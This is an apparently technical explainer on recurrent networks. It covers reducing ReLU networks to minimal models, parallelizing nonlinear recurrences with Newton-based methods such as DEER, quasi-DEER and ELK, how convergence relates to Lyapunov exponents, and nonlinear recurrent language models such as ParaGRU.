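A network with the minimum number of ReLUs needed for a task may still fail to learn it. Tamura and Tanaka therefore train an AL-RNN with ten ReLUs, simplify it and train it again. To simplify it, they compute its fixed points, record which regions it visits and replace some of its ReLUs with the identity. This removes the boundaries that those units create and merges the regions on either side. They never merge two regions with different fixed points.

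Suppose a network with three ReLUs visits the regions 000, 001, 011 and 111, and has fixed points in 000 and 011. Making the third unit linear deletes the last digit and leaves 00, 01 and 11, with the fixed points in 00 and 01. Making the first unit linear as well leaves the minimum of two regions, 0 and 1, with one fixed point in each. Making the second and third units linear would put both fixed points in region 0, so the rule forbids it. The procedure tries all permitted combinations and arranges them in a tree.

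Changing the units also changes the dynamics, so the reduced network needs more training. This training starts from the original weights and gradually turns the selected ReLUs into the identity over 200 epochs or optimization steps. The reduced network learns to match the original's states and the signs of the remaining ReLU units.

Tamura and Tanaka compared this method with training small networks directly, using 30 random starts for each setting. Four tasks were chaotic systems. Three of these were Chua systems, whose trajectories wind around three, four or five scrolls, and the fourth was the Dadras system, which has four wings. The other two tasks tested memory, one with two bits and one with three. The table gives the approximate share of attempts that reached a minimal model.

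| Task | Fixed points | Minimum ReLUs | Direct training | Reduction and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chua, 3 scrolls | 5 | 3 | 23% | 82% |
| Chua, 4 scrolls | 7 | 3 | 3% | 49% |
| Chua, 5 scrolls | 9 | 4 | 3% | 8% |
| Dadras, 4 wings | 5 | 3 | 0% | 15% |
| Two-bit memory | 9 | 4 | 48% | 92% |
| Three-bit memory | 27 | 5 | 29% | 78% |

For the memory tasks, the fixed points are those of an ideal solution, including all its saddles. The networks for these tasks had four and six ReLUs. The method helped on every task but rarely succeeded on the five-scroll Chua and Dadras systems. On the Dadras system, the reduced networks had only 22% of the fixed points in the right place, and the original networks also had some in the wrong place. The minimal model of the Dadras system also needed a sixth region, which had no fixed point.

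The additional training changes the network, so a reduced network is not simply a summary of the original. On the two-bit task, the retrained networks had about 55% of the ideal saddles, compared with 37% for the original networks, and their task error was generally higher. The JSLDS poses the same problem for anyone who wants to explain the original network.

In the 30 original networks trained on Chua systems, 7,024 of 7,233 moves between regions (97.1%) switched exactly one ReLU. Such a move changes only that unit's outgoing connections, so naming the unit that switched explains nearly every change of map in these networks.

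### Larger networks

All of these networks are small. The reduction method tries combinations of ReLUs, and building the tree took a median of 0.2 seconds with 10 ReLUs and 10.2 seconds with 14. If the time kept growing at this rate, 30 ReLUs would take about two years. Even much smaller networks can be hard to explain. *AlgZoo* uses linear pieces to analyze a 10-parameter ReLU network that picks the second-largest of two numbers and is wrong about once in 13,000 cases. But its title describes a collection of models with fewer than 1,500 parameters as "uninterpreted".

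None of these studies counts the regions that a recurrent language model visits, and there are reasons to expect many. The 97.1% figure comes from smooth systems sampled at short intervals, so their states change little between steps. In a language model, each word can change the state a lot and switch many units at once. Brenner and Koppe acknowledge that language tasks may combine the mechanisms they found in more intricate ways. They also ran preliminary tests of sparse nonlinearity in S4, a state-space model, and in a linear transformer, and saw some benefit on the copy and addition tasks. But they note that the nonlinearity's link to fixed points and eigenvalues is less clear when it lies between the layers.

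Any such count would need a careful baseline. A run of 1,000 steps can visit at most 1,000 regions, so a network with 128 ReLUs will always seem to use a tiny part of its 2^128 regions. A more useful measure is how often new inputs revisit the same regions.

Path attribution also depends on the order in which the network visits the regions. A network that uses only three regions can produce up to 3^25, or about 850 billion, different strings of regions over 25 steps, and each string has its own product of matrices. Some of these products may be nearly equal, as in the map with a single α, but finding out requires comparing the matrices.

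## How does Newton's method turn a nonlinear recurrence into a linear one along its whole trajectory?

A PLRNN has a fixed set of affine maps, and its state determines which one applies at each step. A GRU has no such set because its recurrent Jacobian changes smoothly with the state. DEER uses a separate affine map for each time step, so a run of 10,000 steps can use 10,000 different matrices.

These maps are a by-product of DEER, an algorithm that Lim, Zhu and colleagues (2023) developed in *Parallelizing Non-Linear Sequential Models over the Sequence Length* to make recurrent networks faster to train. A modern graphics processor has thousands of cores, but a recurrent network leaves most of them idle, because each state can't be computed until the one before it is known. Danieli, Sarabia and colleagues (2023) published the same algorithm in *DeepPCR* and applied it to the layers of deep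 networks and to diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in many small steps.

Linear recurrences, such as Mamba's, can be computed in parallel. Both groups use this in an algorithm that replaces a nonlinear recurrence with a short series of linear ones, each a better approximation than the last.

### The parallel scan

Write each step of a linear recurrence, h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + b_t, as a pair (A_t, b_t). Taking step 1 and then step 2 gives h_2 = A_2 (A_1 h_0 + b_1) + b_2, so the two steps together make a single affine step with the pair

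```
(A_2 A_1,  A_2 b_1 + b_2)
```

The scan applies this rule to many pairs at once. With eight steps, the first round combines steps 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7–8, the second combines steps 1–4 and 5–8, and the third combines all eight, which gives h_8.

Two more rounds give the maps to the remaining states. The first joins steps 1–4 to 5–6, which gives 1–6. The second adds one step each to 1–2, 1–4 and 1–6, which gives 1–3, 1–5 and 1–7. Every h_t now has a single affine map from h_0. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the sequence length, so a sequence of about a million steps takes 39 rounds with enough processors.

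Nonlinear updates can be composed in any grouping, so in principle the scan would work for them too. *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation* (Gonzalez, 2026) explains that it fails in practice because the computer has to store the combined function. Two affine maps combine into an affine map of the same size, but if the update is h → 0.5h² + x, two steps make a polynomial of degree 4, and 20 steps make one whose degree exceeds a million.

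Gonzalez reports that Hyafil and Kung showed in 1975 that parallel processors speed up linear recurrences, but in general don't speed up recurrences built from polynomials of degree above one. DEER is consistent with this result because it saves time only when a few linear recurrences are enough.

### Guessing every state at once

DEER starts with a guess for the whole trajectory. Write g_t for the guessed state at step t, with g_0 equal to the true starting state h_0. The residual at step t is the error of the guess over that one step:

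```
r_t = g_t − F(g_{t-1}, x_t)
```

We can compute all the residuals at the same time, because each one depends only on two neighbouring guesses and an input. They are all zero only for the true trajectory, since r_1 = 0 makes g_1 correct, r_2 = 0 then makes g_2 correct, and so on. Running the network is therefore equivalent to finding the root of a large system of equations.

Newton's method finds a root by replacing a function with its tangent at the current guess, solving for the tangent's root, and repeating from there. The only nonlinear part of the residual is F, and its tangent at g_{t-1} is

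```
F(h, x_t) ≈ F(g_{t-1}, x_t) + J_t (h − g_{t-1})
```

where J_t is the recurrent Jacobian at the guessed state g_{t-1}. If we replace F by its tangent and set every residual to zero, we get a linear recurrence:

```
h_t = J_t h_{t-1} + b_t
b_t = F(g_{t-1}, x_t) − J_t g_{t-1}
```

A parallel scan solves this recurrence, and its states become the next guess. One round of linearizing and solving is a pass.

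Lim and colleagues derived the same recurrence another way, which shows why the Jacobian is the right matrix. They added an arbitrary matrix times the previous state to both sides of the update, then asked how the error of the guess changes from one pass to the next. To first order, it changes in proportion to the difference between the Jacobian and the chosen matrix. Choosing the Jacobian makes this term zero and leaves only second-order errors.

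If the update is already linear in the state, as in Mamba, its tangent is the update itself. Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) point out in *ParaRNN* that the first Newton pass then gives the exact trajectory from any initial guess.

### A worked example

Take a state with a single number and the update

```
h_t = 0.5 h_{t-1}² + x_t
```

with h_0 = 1 and the inputs 0, 0.5 and 0. Running it in the ordinary way gives the states 0.5, 0.625 and 0.1953125.

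The derivative of the update is h_{t-1}, so J_t = g_{t-1} and b_t = x_t − 0.5 g_{t-1}². Starting from a guess of zero for all three states, DEER produces the following.

| Pass | Matrices J_1, J_2, J_3 | Offsets b_1, b_2, b_3 | States h_1, h_2, h_3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | −0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 2 | 1, 0.5, 0.5 | −0.5, 0.375, −0.125 | 0.5, 0.625, 0.1875 |
| 3 | 1, 0.5, 0.625 | −0.5, 0.375, −0.1953125 | 0.5, 0.625, 0.1953125 |

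In the first pass, the guessed states are zero, so the derivatives at steps 2 and 3 are zero. The linear model therefore has no connection between the three states, and it gets only h_1 right. The second pass linearizes around 0.5 at both steps, which gets h_2 right and h_3 nearly right, and the third pass gets all three states exactly right.

The third pass is exact, but a program can't detect that without the answer to compare against. The implementation by Lim and colleagues stops when a pass changes no state by more than a set tolerance, 10⁻⁴ for 32-bit numbers. Here it would run a fourth pass, find no change, and stop.

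Newton's method needs fewer passes when the first guess is better. Starting from (0.5, 0.6, 0), the first pass already gives 0.5, 0.625 and 0.195. The weights change only slightly between training updates, so Lim and colleagues suggest storing each trajectory as the first guess for the next update if there is enough memory.

### Each pass fixes at least one more state

The number of correct states in the example went from one to two to three. To see why this always happens, write the linear recurrence as

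```
h_t = F(g_{t-1}, x_t) + J_t (h_{t-1} − g_{t-1})
```

If the guess for step t − 1 is correct and the new pass leaves it unchanged, the bracket is zero and h_t = F(g_{t-1}, x_t), which is the true state. Since h_0 is correct from the start, the first pass makes h_1 correct, the second makes h_2 correct and leaves h_1 unchanged, and after T passes all T states are correct.

Newton's method is not guaranteed to converge in general. Gonzalez gives the example of the cube root, where each step doubles the distance from the root and lands on the other side of it. Both 2023 papers left open whether their algorithm could fail to converge from a bad guess. *Towards Scalable and Stable Parallelization of Nonlinear RNNs* (Gonzalez, Warrington and colleagues, 2024) proved that the algorithm converges in at most T passes. Gonzalez's thesis credits Bellen and Zennaro with the same result in 1989. The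 proof assumes exact arithmetic, but on a real computer the intermediate numbers can overflow.

If DEER needed all T passes, it would save no time, because running the network normally also fixes one state per step, and each step takes less computation than a pass. DEER is worthwhile because the later states usually become accurate long before pass T. In the second pass above, h_3 was off by only 0.0078, which is half the square of 0.125, the error in the previous guess for h_2. Near the true trajectory, each pass roughly squares the error, so a few passes can be enough even for a long sequence, though the number depends on the network.

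The proof works for any matrix in place of J_t, because the bracket is zero and so is its product with any matrix. This is why quasi-DEER can use matrices that take less computation and still reach the same states. With zeros for all the matrices, the example still reaches 0.5, 0.625 and 0.1953125, but the final linear model has no connections between steps. So correct states are not evidence that the matrices are the network's Jacobians.

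### The linear system at convergence

With the full Jacobian, the example ends with three affine steps:

```
h_1 = 1     h_0 − 0.5
h_2 = 0.5   h_1 + 0.375
h_3 = 0.625 h_2 − 0.1953125
```

Starting from h_0 = 1, they reproduce the nonlinear trajectory exactly. Unrolling them gives h_3 as a sum of four terms, one from h_0 and one from each offset:

```
0.1953125 = 0.3125 − 0.15625 + 0.234375 − 0.1953125
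```

These are not yet shares for the inputs, because each offset contains a constant left over from the linearization as well as the input.

In larger networks, the precision of the arithmetic limits how closely DEER's states match those computed step by step. Lim and colleagues ran an untrained two-unit GRU for 10,000 steps, and the largest difference between the two was about 1.8 × 10⁻⁷, close to the rounding error of 32-bit floating-point numbers.

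When DEER converges, its guess is the true trajectory, so each J_t is the recurrent Jacobian at a state the network visited. The resulting linear recurrence is the tangent linearization of every step. For a GRU, each Jacobian includes the terms for the gates. The JSLDS evaluates its Jacobians at expansion points instead, so its matrices can differ from DEER's even where the states agree.

You can compute the linear system without Newton's method by running the network one step at a time, recording the states, and computing the Jacobian at each one. DEER's passes find the same states in parallel. Once they have converged, the matrices don't depend on the first guess or the number of passes.

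In a PLRNN, the matrix is F_D everywhere in a linear region, so a pass depends only on which regions the guesses fall in. If each guess is in the same region as the corresponding true state, the next pass gives the exact trajectory, however far off the guesses are. The SCYFI search for cycles relies on the same property.

But linear pieces don't guarantee fewer passes, because a guess in the wrong region gives the wrong matrix. When Danieli and colleagues (2023) applied the method to the layers of feedforward networks, it generally took more passes with ReLU than with smoother activation functions such as the logistic. It took at most six passes in all their tests on these networks, and the number hardly changed with depth.

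### Products of Jacobians between every pair of steps

Newton's method can also treat the trajectory as one long vector. Let R be the matrix of derivatives of all the residuals with respect to all the guessed states. For three steps it is

```
[  I      0     0 ]
[ −J_2    I     0 ]
[  0     −J_3   I ]
```

where I is the identity matrix. Each residual involves only two neighbouring states, so there are only two diagonals of blocks. J_1 does not appear, because h_0 is not an unknown. A pass changes the guess by −R⁻¹ r, where r is the vector of all the residuals.

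For 10,000 steps of a 64-unit network, R has 640,000 rows, so nobody would build it or invert it directly. Solving the linear recurrence has the same effect. The inverse is still worth writing out:

```
[ I          0     0 ]
[ J_2        I     0 ]
[ J_3 J_2    J_3   I ]
```

Each block below the diagonal, in row t and column j, is J_t ... J_{j+1}, the product of the Jacobians between steps j and t. It measures how a small change in state j affects state t. In the example at convergence, the bottom row is 0.3125, 0.625 and 1. If we raise the first input from 0 to 0.01, the linear prediction is that h_3 rises by 0.3125 × 0.01 = 0.003125, and it actually rises by about 0.00317.

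Each correction that DEER makes is therefore itself a sum over earlier steps, as Danieli and colleagues (2025) write out:

```
change in g_t = − Σ_j J_t ... J_{j+1} r_j
```

with j running from 1 to t. In the second pass of the example, h_3 changes from 0 to 0.1875. Of this, 0.125 corrects the error at step 3 itself. The other 0.0625 corrects the error of 0.125 at step 2, which a Jacobian of 0.5 carries forward.

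Tangent path attribution uses the same products of Jacobians. To find how input x_j affects state t, we multiply J_t ... J_{j+1} by the input Jacobian at step j and then by the input. At convergence, DEER and attribution use the same matrix of these products, which DEER applies to the errors of a guess and attribution applies to the inputs. Each product is also a sum over paths through individual units, as in a linear recurrence with fixed matrices.

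### One linear solve for the backward pass

Training needs the gradient of a loss L with respect to every state. Write p_t for the column of derivatives of L with respect to h_t, counting its effect on all later states. Working backwards from the last step,

```
p_{t-1} = J_tᵀ p_t + (direct effect of h_{t-1} on L)
```

where ᵀ marks the transpose. This is ordinary backpropagation, and it is linear in p even when the network is not. There is nothing to guess, so a single parallel scan computes all the gradients. If L is simply h_3 in the example, the result is p_3 = 1, p_2 = 0.625 and p_1 = 0.3125, the bottom row of the inverse.

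Lim and colleagues note that this works even if the forward run was sequential, for example because the passes didn't converge. Attributions can therefore be computed for a trained network by running it sequentially, then using a single scan to find the effect of every earlier state on one chosen output.

However, the scan sums over all the routes between a state and the output. In a 64-unit network, two units separated by five intermediate states are connected by 64⁵, or about a billion, routes. Separating these routes requires the individual Jacobians, not just the gradients.

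Danieli and colleagues (2023) tested the method on feedforward networks. The forward pass, which needs several linear solves, ran up to 30 times faster, and the backward pass, which needs only one, ran up to 200 times faster. The method began to save time at about 128 layers in the forward pass and about 32 in the backward pass.

### What the full Jacobian costs

Running a network sequentially requires storing only the current state, or D numbers for D units. DEER stores a D × D matrix for every step at the same time. Gonzalez and colleagues compare the costs for a sequence of length T, ignoring constant factors:

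| | Memory | Total work |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential evaluation | D | T D² |
| One pass of DEER | T D² | T D³ |

The number of multiplications grows with the cube of the number of units because the scan multiplies matrices by matrices, whereas a normal step multiplies a matrix by a vector. With 64 units, a product of two matrices takes 262,144 multiplications and a matrix times a vector takes 4,096. The extra work is worthwhile only if there are enough processors to share it.

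Lim and colleagues made the first measurements on GRUs, using untrained networks and random inputs. They ran 16 sequences at a time on an Nvidia V100, a graphics processor from 2017. For a network with one unit and sequences of a million steps, sequential evaluation took 8.7 seconds and DEER took 15 milliseconds. When they included the gradient computation, DEER was more than 1,000 times faster.

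A one-unit GRU is close to the best case for DEER, because each step involves so little work that a sequential run barely uses the processor. At 10,000 steps, the speedup was 114 for one unit, 8.9 for 16, 4.2 for 32 and 1.3 for 64. With 64 units and longer sequences, DEER ran out of memory. On the newer A100, DEER was slower than the ordinary method at 32 units. Solving the linear recurrence took about two thirds of the time in a single pass at that size.

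The number of passes depends on the states that the network visits, so a speedup on an untrained network may not carry over to training. Lim and colleagues therefore also trained a classifier with five GRU layers of 24 units each. Its task was to classify worms as normal or as having one of four mutations, based on recordings of their movement that were each 17,984 time steps long. Training was up to 22 times faster with DEER, so a run that would have taken more than a day took about an hour. Validation accuracy followed a similar course with and without DEER.

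To avoid work that grows with the cube of the number of units, they also split a layer of 256 units into 32 separate GRUs of eight units each. The layer's Jacobian then consists of 32 small blocks, and multiplying two such Jacobians takes about a thousandth of the work. On images read pixel by pixel, this network trained about three times faster with DEER than sequentially. But its 32 parts can't influence one another within a recurrent layer, so it is a different network from a 256-unit GRU.

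## When does parallel Newton evaluation converge, and what has it been used to train?

DEER always finishes a sequence of T steps within T passes, but it saves time only if it needs far fewer. For 30,000 steps, the parallel scan in each pass needs 29 rounds. Even if a round took no longer than one step of the network, DEER would have to finish within about 1,000 passes to save time. Each round also multiplies matrices, so the real limit is lower.

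The guarantee is still useful when the numbers in later states overflow. Gonzalez and colleagues (2024) reset those states to zero and continue, which keeps the states that are already correct and effectively restarts the rest of the sequence. This always reaches the right answer, though it can take a very long time.

### Errors that fade and errors that grow

The number of passes depends mostly on how the Jacobians propagate errors. If the state is a single number and the guess for step t − 1 is off by e, the tangent at that guess misses the true next state by about ½F″e², where F″ is the second derivative of the update. This becomes a new error at step t in the next pass, and the derivatives at steps t + 1, t + 2 and so on multiply it as it carries forward.

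Squaring makes small errors smaller, but the derivatives can make them larger again. If the derivatives all equal 0.5, an error halves at every step, so new errors of size ε at every step add up to at most 2ε. If they all equal 2, an error grows by a factor of about 10^15 in 50 steps.

The largest Lyapunov exponent is the long-run average of this growth:

```
λ = lim (1/T) log ‖J_T ... J_2 J_1‖      as T → ∞
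```

The double bars stand for the norm of the product, which is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. With one unit, λ is simply the average of log |derivative| along the trajectory. Compare two updates:

```
h_t = 1 − 0.5 |h_{t-1}|      derivative ±0.5      λ = log 0.5 = −0.69
h_t = 1 − 2 |h_{t-1}|        derivative ±2        λ = log 2   = +0.69
```

Both updates keep a state that starts between −1 and 1 within that range. Two runs that start a millionth apart differ by about a trillionth after 20 steps of the first update, but after 20 steps of the second, the gap is as large as the states themselves. Because its states stay bounded while nearby trajectories separate like this, the second update is chaotic.

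The Lyapunov exponent depends on the trajectory as well as the network. In the network h_t = tanh(2 h_{t-1}), a trajectory that starts at any positive value converges to 0.958 and has an exponent of −1.8, but one that starts at exactly 0 stays there and has an exponent of +0.69.

### Small residuals and wrong states

Gonzalez, Kozachkov and colleagues (2025), in *Predictability Enables Parallelization of Nonlinear State Space Models*, relate this exponent to the number of passes and call a system predictable if λ is negative. They treat DEER as a method for minimizing half the sum of the squared residuals, and ask how large the errors in the states can be when the residuals are small.

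Suppose that, for every k, the norm of a product of k successive Jacobians is at most a e^{λk} for some constant a. Their bound then implies that

```
error in the states ≤ a (1 + e^λ + e^{2λ} + ... + e^{(T−1)λ}) × size of the residuals
```

With a = 1 and λ = −0.69, the sum in brackets never exceeds 2 for any sequence length, but with λ = +0.69 it reaches about 10^301 after 1,000 steps.

A chaotic network can come close to this worst case. If we shift the first state by a tiny ε and run the network normally from there, every later state follows exactly from the one before, so the only nonzero residual is ε. But the trajectory soon becomes unrelated to the true one. Because its residuals are almost zero, this is a problem for any method that works by shrinking the residuals, not just Newton's method.

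Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) prove that the error eventually shrinks by at least a constant factor per pass. Once the guess is close enough, it takes only a few more passes to converge. If λ is negative, the number of passes can therefore grow with log T instead of T. Each pass also takes time proportional to log T, so the total time can be proportional to (log T)².

The (log T)² result holds only if a multiplier in the bound does not grow exponentially with the length of the sequence. The multiplier provably stays small when λ is negative enough, so the guarantee is weaker for a network that barely contracts.

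Networks with a long memory are near the boundary. A running total stored along a line attractor neither grows nor shrinks, so λ is about 0 and the sum in brackets equals T. This linear growth is far slower than exponential growth, but it still makes the bound worse as the sequence gets longer. Stronger contraction makes a network easier to run in parallel, but it also makes the network forget its early inputs sooner.

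### The threshold at zero

To test the theory, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) generated recurrent networks with random weights and varied λ by scaling the weights with a single parameter. They tried 50 values of λ with each of 20 random seeds, on sequences of 1,000 steps. DEER needed few passes when λ was negative, and the number rose sharply at λ = 0. On an Nvidia H100 processor, DEER was about ten times faster than sequential evaluation for predictable networks and about ten times slower for unpredictable ones. Quasi-Newton methods and gradient descent also needed more steps as λ rose.

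They then ran nine chaotic systems for 30,000 steps each. For comparison, they also ran an observer of each system, a copy that receives partial measurements of the original and uses them to correct itself. These corrections shrink the observer's errors over time, so its exponent is negative.

| System | λ of the system | Passes | λ of the observer | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz | 1.02 | 30,000 | −6.28 | 3 |
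| Rössler | 0.01 | 29,288 | −0.07 | 7 |
| Thomas | 0.01 | 12,747 | −3.07 | 7 |
| ABC | 0.16 | 4,243 | −0.08 | 3 |
| Chua's circuit | 0.02 | 697 | −1.37 | 14 |

The other four systems needed more than 29,000 passes each, while their observers needed two or three. The sign of λ separates the two groups perfectly, but its size does not reliably predict the number of passes. Chua's circuit has a slightly larger λ than the Rössler system but needed about one-fortieth as many passes.

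A predictable trajectory may also cross unstable regions. Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) simulated a particle that moves randomly in a landscape with two wells. Its motion is stable inside each well and unstable between them, but the particle spends most of its time in the wells, and λ is −0.0145. The number of passes grew more slowly than the sequence length. The usual first guess sets every state to zero, which lies in the unstable region, so a better guess might save passes.

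They also suggest reading a stable network as a stack of about log T linear systems, one per pass, with nonlinearities between them. This reading is of limited use for attribution, because only the last pass linearizes the network at states it actually visits.

### Cheaper matrices

The passes still reach the true states if a cheaper matrix A_t takes the place of the full Jacobian. Several methods differ only in the choice of A_t:

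| Method | A_t | Numbers to store for the matrices |
|---|---|---|
| DEER | full recurrent Jacobian | T D² |
| Quasi-DEER | diagonal of the recurrent Jacobian | T D |
| Picard iteration | identity | none |
| Jacobi iteration | zero | none |

Picard iteration assumes that an error in one state passes unchanged to the next. Jacobi iteration assumes that the error has no effect on the next state, so each pass applies F to the old guesses. In the example h_t = 0.5 h_{t-1}² + x_t from the previous section, the exact third state is 0.1953. After two passes from a guess of zero, DEER gives 0.1875, while Picard and Jacobi iteration both give 0.125.

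Gonzalez's thesis places Picard and Jacobi iteration in the quasi-DEER family and includes cases where each does badly. Picard iteration approximates the Jacobian with the identity, so it does badly on recurrent networks, whose Jacobians can be far from the identity. Jacobi iteration approximates the Jacobian with zero, so it does badly on a simulation that moves the state only slightly at each step, where the Jacobian is close to the identity. Earlier researchers in parallel computation often preferred Jacobi iteration, possibly because a Newton pass took too much computation on older machines.

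Quasi-DEER keeps some information about the network but needs much less computation and memory per pass than DEER. On untrained GRUs, Gonzalez and colleagues (2024) found that both methods were up to 20 times faster than sequential evaluation, and that quasi-DEER used up to ten times less memory than DEER. They also repeated the worm classification experiment of Lim and colleagues. Quasi-DEER needed about twice as many passes as DEER, but each took about a fifth of the time, so a training step was 2.5 times faster and the whole run took 4 hours instead of 11. Validation accuracy was similar, even though they also used quasi-DEER's diagonal matrices to compute the gradients.

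Even the diagonal of the Jacobian J can be slow to compute, because automatic differentiation normally needs D evaluations of the update. *Parallelizing MCMC Across the Sequence Length* (Zoltowski, Wu and colleagues, 2025) estimates it with one. The method draws a vector z whose entries are randomly +1 or −1, computes J z, and multiplies the result by z entry by entry. For the matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), this gives (a + b, c + d) if the two signs agree and (a − b, d − c) if they differ. The average of the two is the diagonal, (a, d).

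Zoltowski and colleagues applied the parallel method to Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws samples from a probability distribution in a sequence of steps. In one example, it reproduced a chain of 100,000 samples in 147 passes. Each step accepts or rejects a proposed move, and this abrupt choice has no useful derivative, so they replaced it with a smooth function when computing the matrices. The passes still converged to the exact chain.

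The diagonal matrices of quasi-DEER can mislead attribution because they omit every path from one unit to another, including any the network relies on.

### Limiting the size of a pass

Where the Jacobians amplify errors, one can stop each pass from moving too far. Gonzalez and colleagues (2024) do this with an algorithm called ELK, which chooses the change Δ in the whole trajectory that minimizes

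```
½ |r + R Δ|² + ½ κ |Δ|²
```

where r contains the residuals and R their derivatives, as in the previous section. With κ = 0 this is DEER. A larger κ penalizes large changes, which keeps the new guess in the neighbourhood where the tangents are accurate.

This problem has the same form as a Kalman filter, which combines a linear model's predictions with noisy measurements. The old guess serves as the measurement. Each new state is a mixture of the linear model's prediction and the old guess, so the previous state has less influence on it. With one unit, the mixing multiplies each derivative by at most 1/(1 + κ), so with κ = 1 a derivative of 1.9 becomes at most 0.95. When the old guess is already correct, it equals the prediction, so the mixing changes nothing.

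A parallel scan can also run the filter. ELK takes as much computation per pass as DEER, up to a constant factor, and quasi-ELK, a version with diagonal Jacobians, takes as little as quasi-DEER.

Gonzalez and colleagues (2024) tested all four methods on a GRU with three hidden units that feeds each output back in as its next input. All four converged quickly on the untrained network. After the network learned to generate a noisy sine wave, DEER and quasi-DEER became unstable and converged only through repeated resets to zero, while ELK and quasi-ELK stayed stable. Quasi-ELK took 221 milliseconds and DEER took 1,225, but an ordinary sequential run took 96. Speedups measured on untrained networks may not hold after training, which can move a network to the edge of stability.

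### Nonlinear recurrent language models

Training can also be kept away from that edge by design. Apple's ParaRNN, by Danieli and colleagues (2025), changes the GRU and the LSTM so that their Jacobians are simple and Newton's method converges fast. Their ParaGRU keeps the form of the GRU, but the matrices that multiply the old state are all diagonal. The update gate, for example, becomes

```
z_t = σ(a_z ⊙ h_{t-1} + B_z x_t + b_z)
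```

where a_z is a vector with one weight per unit.

In a ParaGRU, each unit's gates depend on that unit's own past and on the whole current input, but not on the other units' past. The layer is therefore a set of independent one-unit GRUs, and its recurrent Jacobian is exactly diagonal. The off-diagonal entries that Quasi-DEER discards are already zero. The ParaLSTM carries two numbers per unit, so its Jacobian has one 2 × 2 block per unit.

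Three Newton passes were enough in all the ParaRNN experiments. Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) attribute the fast convergence to contraction, because ParaRNN limits the norms of its weight matrices. The parallel version ran up to 665 times faster than a naive sequential one. At a length of 512 tokens, the forward pass was about 2.6 times faster than Mamba's for the ParaGRU and 1.5 times faster for the ParaLSTM.

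Danieli and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 7 billion parameters on SlimPajama, a large text dataset. They started from a transformer, replaced attention with the recurrent cell, and added convolutions and gated connections taken from Mamba. The table compares their largest models by perplexity (lower is better) and by percent accuracy on three multiple-choice tests.

| Model, about 7 billion parameters | Perplexity | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | MMLU |
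|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba2 | 8.62 | 40.0 | 69.8 | 26.6 |
| ParaLSTM | 9.16 | 37.5 | 62.5 | 25.3 |
| ParaGRU | 9.19 | 39.7 | 65.9 | 25.3 |
| Transformer | 9.55 | 34.3 | 63.0 | 23.1 |

Mamba2, which has a linear recurrence, did best on every measure. The MMLU scores mean little, because guessing among four answers gives 25%. Danieli and colleagues claim only that classic recurrent networks can compete when trained at this scale, and the perplexities support that claim.

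The nonlinear recurrence made a clearer difference on parity, a small synthetic task in which a model must determine whether a sequence contains an odd number of ones. With a single layer and only the recurrent cell trained, both new cells reached 100% accuracy. Mamba2 scored 51% and a transformer 53%, close to chance.

### Following one unit through a ParaGRU

Tracing an influence through time is much easier in a ParaGRU layer than in an ordinary GRU, because each ParaGRU unit's state affects only that unit's later states. Over six steps, this leaves one route, whose strength is the product of six scalars, compared with about a billion routes in a 64-unit GRU. In a ParaLSTM, each unit has two state values, and the influence can switch between them at each of the five intermediate steps, giving 32 routes from a given starting value to a given final value.

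Replacing the weight matrices in the GRU's Jacobian formula with single weights gives each factor, so the factors still change with the trajectory. The one-unit GRU in which freezing the gates gave x_1 the wrong credit is a ParaGRU without the candidate's recurrent term.

An input feature can also be a direction spread over several units. If it is spread over 50, there are 50 separate chains, and each multiplies its unit by a different factor. The direction can therefore rotate over time, even though no unit affects another.

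Danieli and colleagues mix the units outside the recurrence, in the MLP layers that follow each recurrent layer. Every gate in the next recurrent layer receives a mixture of all the units below, so a path through the whole model still has to cross the MLPs.

### Training on chaotic data

Most natural systems that scientists want to model are chaotic, and DEER performs worst on them. *Parallel-in-Time Training of Recurrent Neural Networks for Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (Hess, Götz and Durstewitz, 2026) solves this problem with the gentler form of teacher forcing already used for PLRNNs, which mixes a share α of the data into the state. If the data determine every unit, this multiplies the Jacobian by 1 − α.

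If the network's Jacobians all have norm at most 1.25, then with α = 0.3 the forced network's Jacobians all have norm at most 0.875. Its Lyapunov exponent is therefore at most log 0.875, or about −0.13, even if the free network is chaotic. As in an observer, the data keep correcting the forced network's state. They also provide a good first guess for the trajectory.

DEER converged in two passes when there was enough forcing and the network had no more units than observed quantities. The second pass only confirmed the result of the first. Hess and colleagues prove convergence only for this case. Networks with more units than observed quantities needed more passes but still converged in their tests. Training with DEER on the Lorenz-63 system was up to 870 times faster than sequential training, for four units and sequences of 32,768 steps.

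The speed let them test whether training on longer sequences helps. They used two systems with slow rhythms, a Lorenz-96 system driven by a wave that repeats every 15,000 steps and a model neuron that can pause for over 10,000 steps between bursts of spikes. Models trained on longer sequences reproduced the long-run behavior better, even with the amount of data per update held fixed. On the Lorenz-96 system, training with the longest sequences took about 10 minutes, and they estimate that the sequential method would have taken 34 hours.

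Diagonal Jacobians did much worse here than in the worm experiment. On Lorenz-63 they needed about 100 times more passes, and when the network could observe only one of the three variables, 14 of 20 runs diverged. To infer the unobserved variables, a network has to combine information from several units over time, and a diagonal gradient omits the terms that describe these combinations. The worm classifier may have depended less on such combinations.

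Hess and colleagues also compared their networks with linear recurrences on recordings from a rat or mouse neuron. The mismatch in long-run behavior was 0.68 for the network trained with DEER, 6.2 for a linear state-space model and 50.3 for a model based on Mamba-2. They attribute the gap more to training than to architecture. A linear recurrence receives the true previous value at every training step, so it never learns to handle its own errors, as it must when it runs freely.

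The matrices from this method describe the forced network. With α = 0.3 on every unit, a product of 20 of them is 0.7^20 (about 1/1,250) times the corresponding product of the update's own Jacobians. Attributions for the free network require running it without forcing and recomputing its Jacobians. That run takes one step at a time, because DEER would again need a very large number of passes.

### Why linear recurrences are easier

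Merrill, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* that there is a limit to how far a better solver can close the remaining gap between linear and nonlinear recurrences. They measure parallel time by circuit depth, the number of gates on the longest path from input to output when each gate has a limited number of inputs. A transformer needs a depth proportional to log n for n tokens. A linear recurrence needs slightly more, by a factor of about 3 for sequences of 64,000 to a million tokens.

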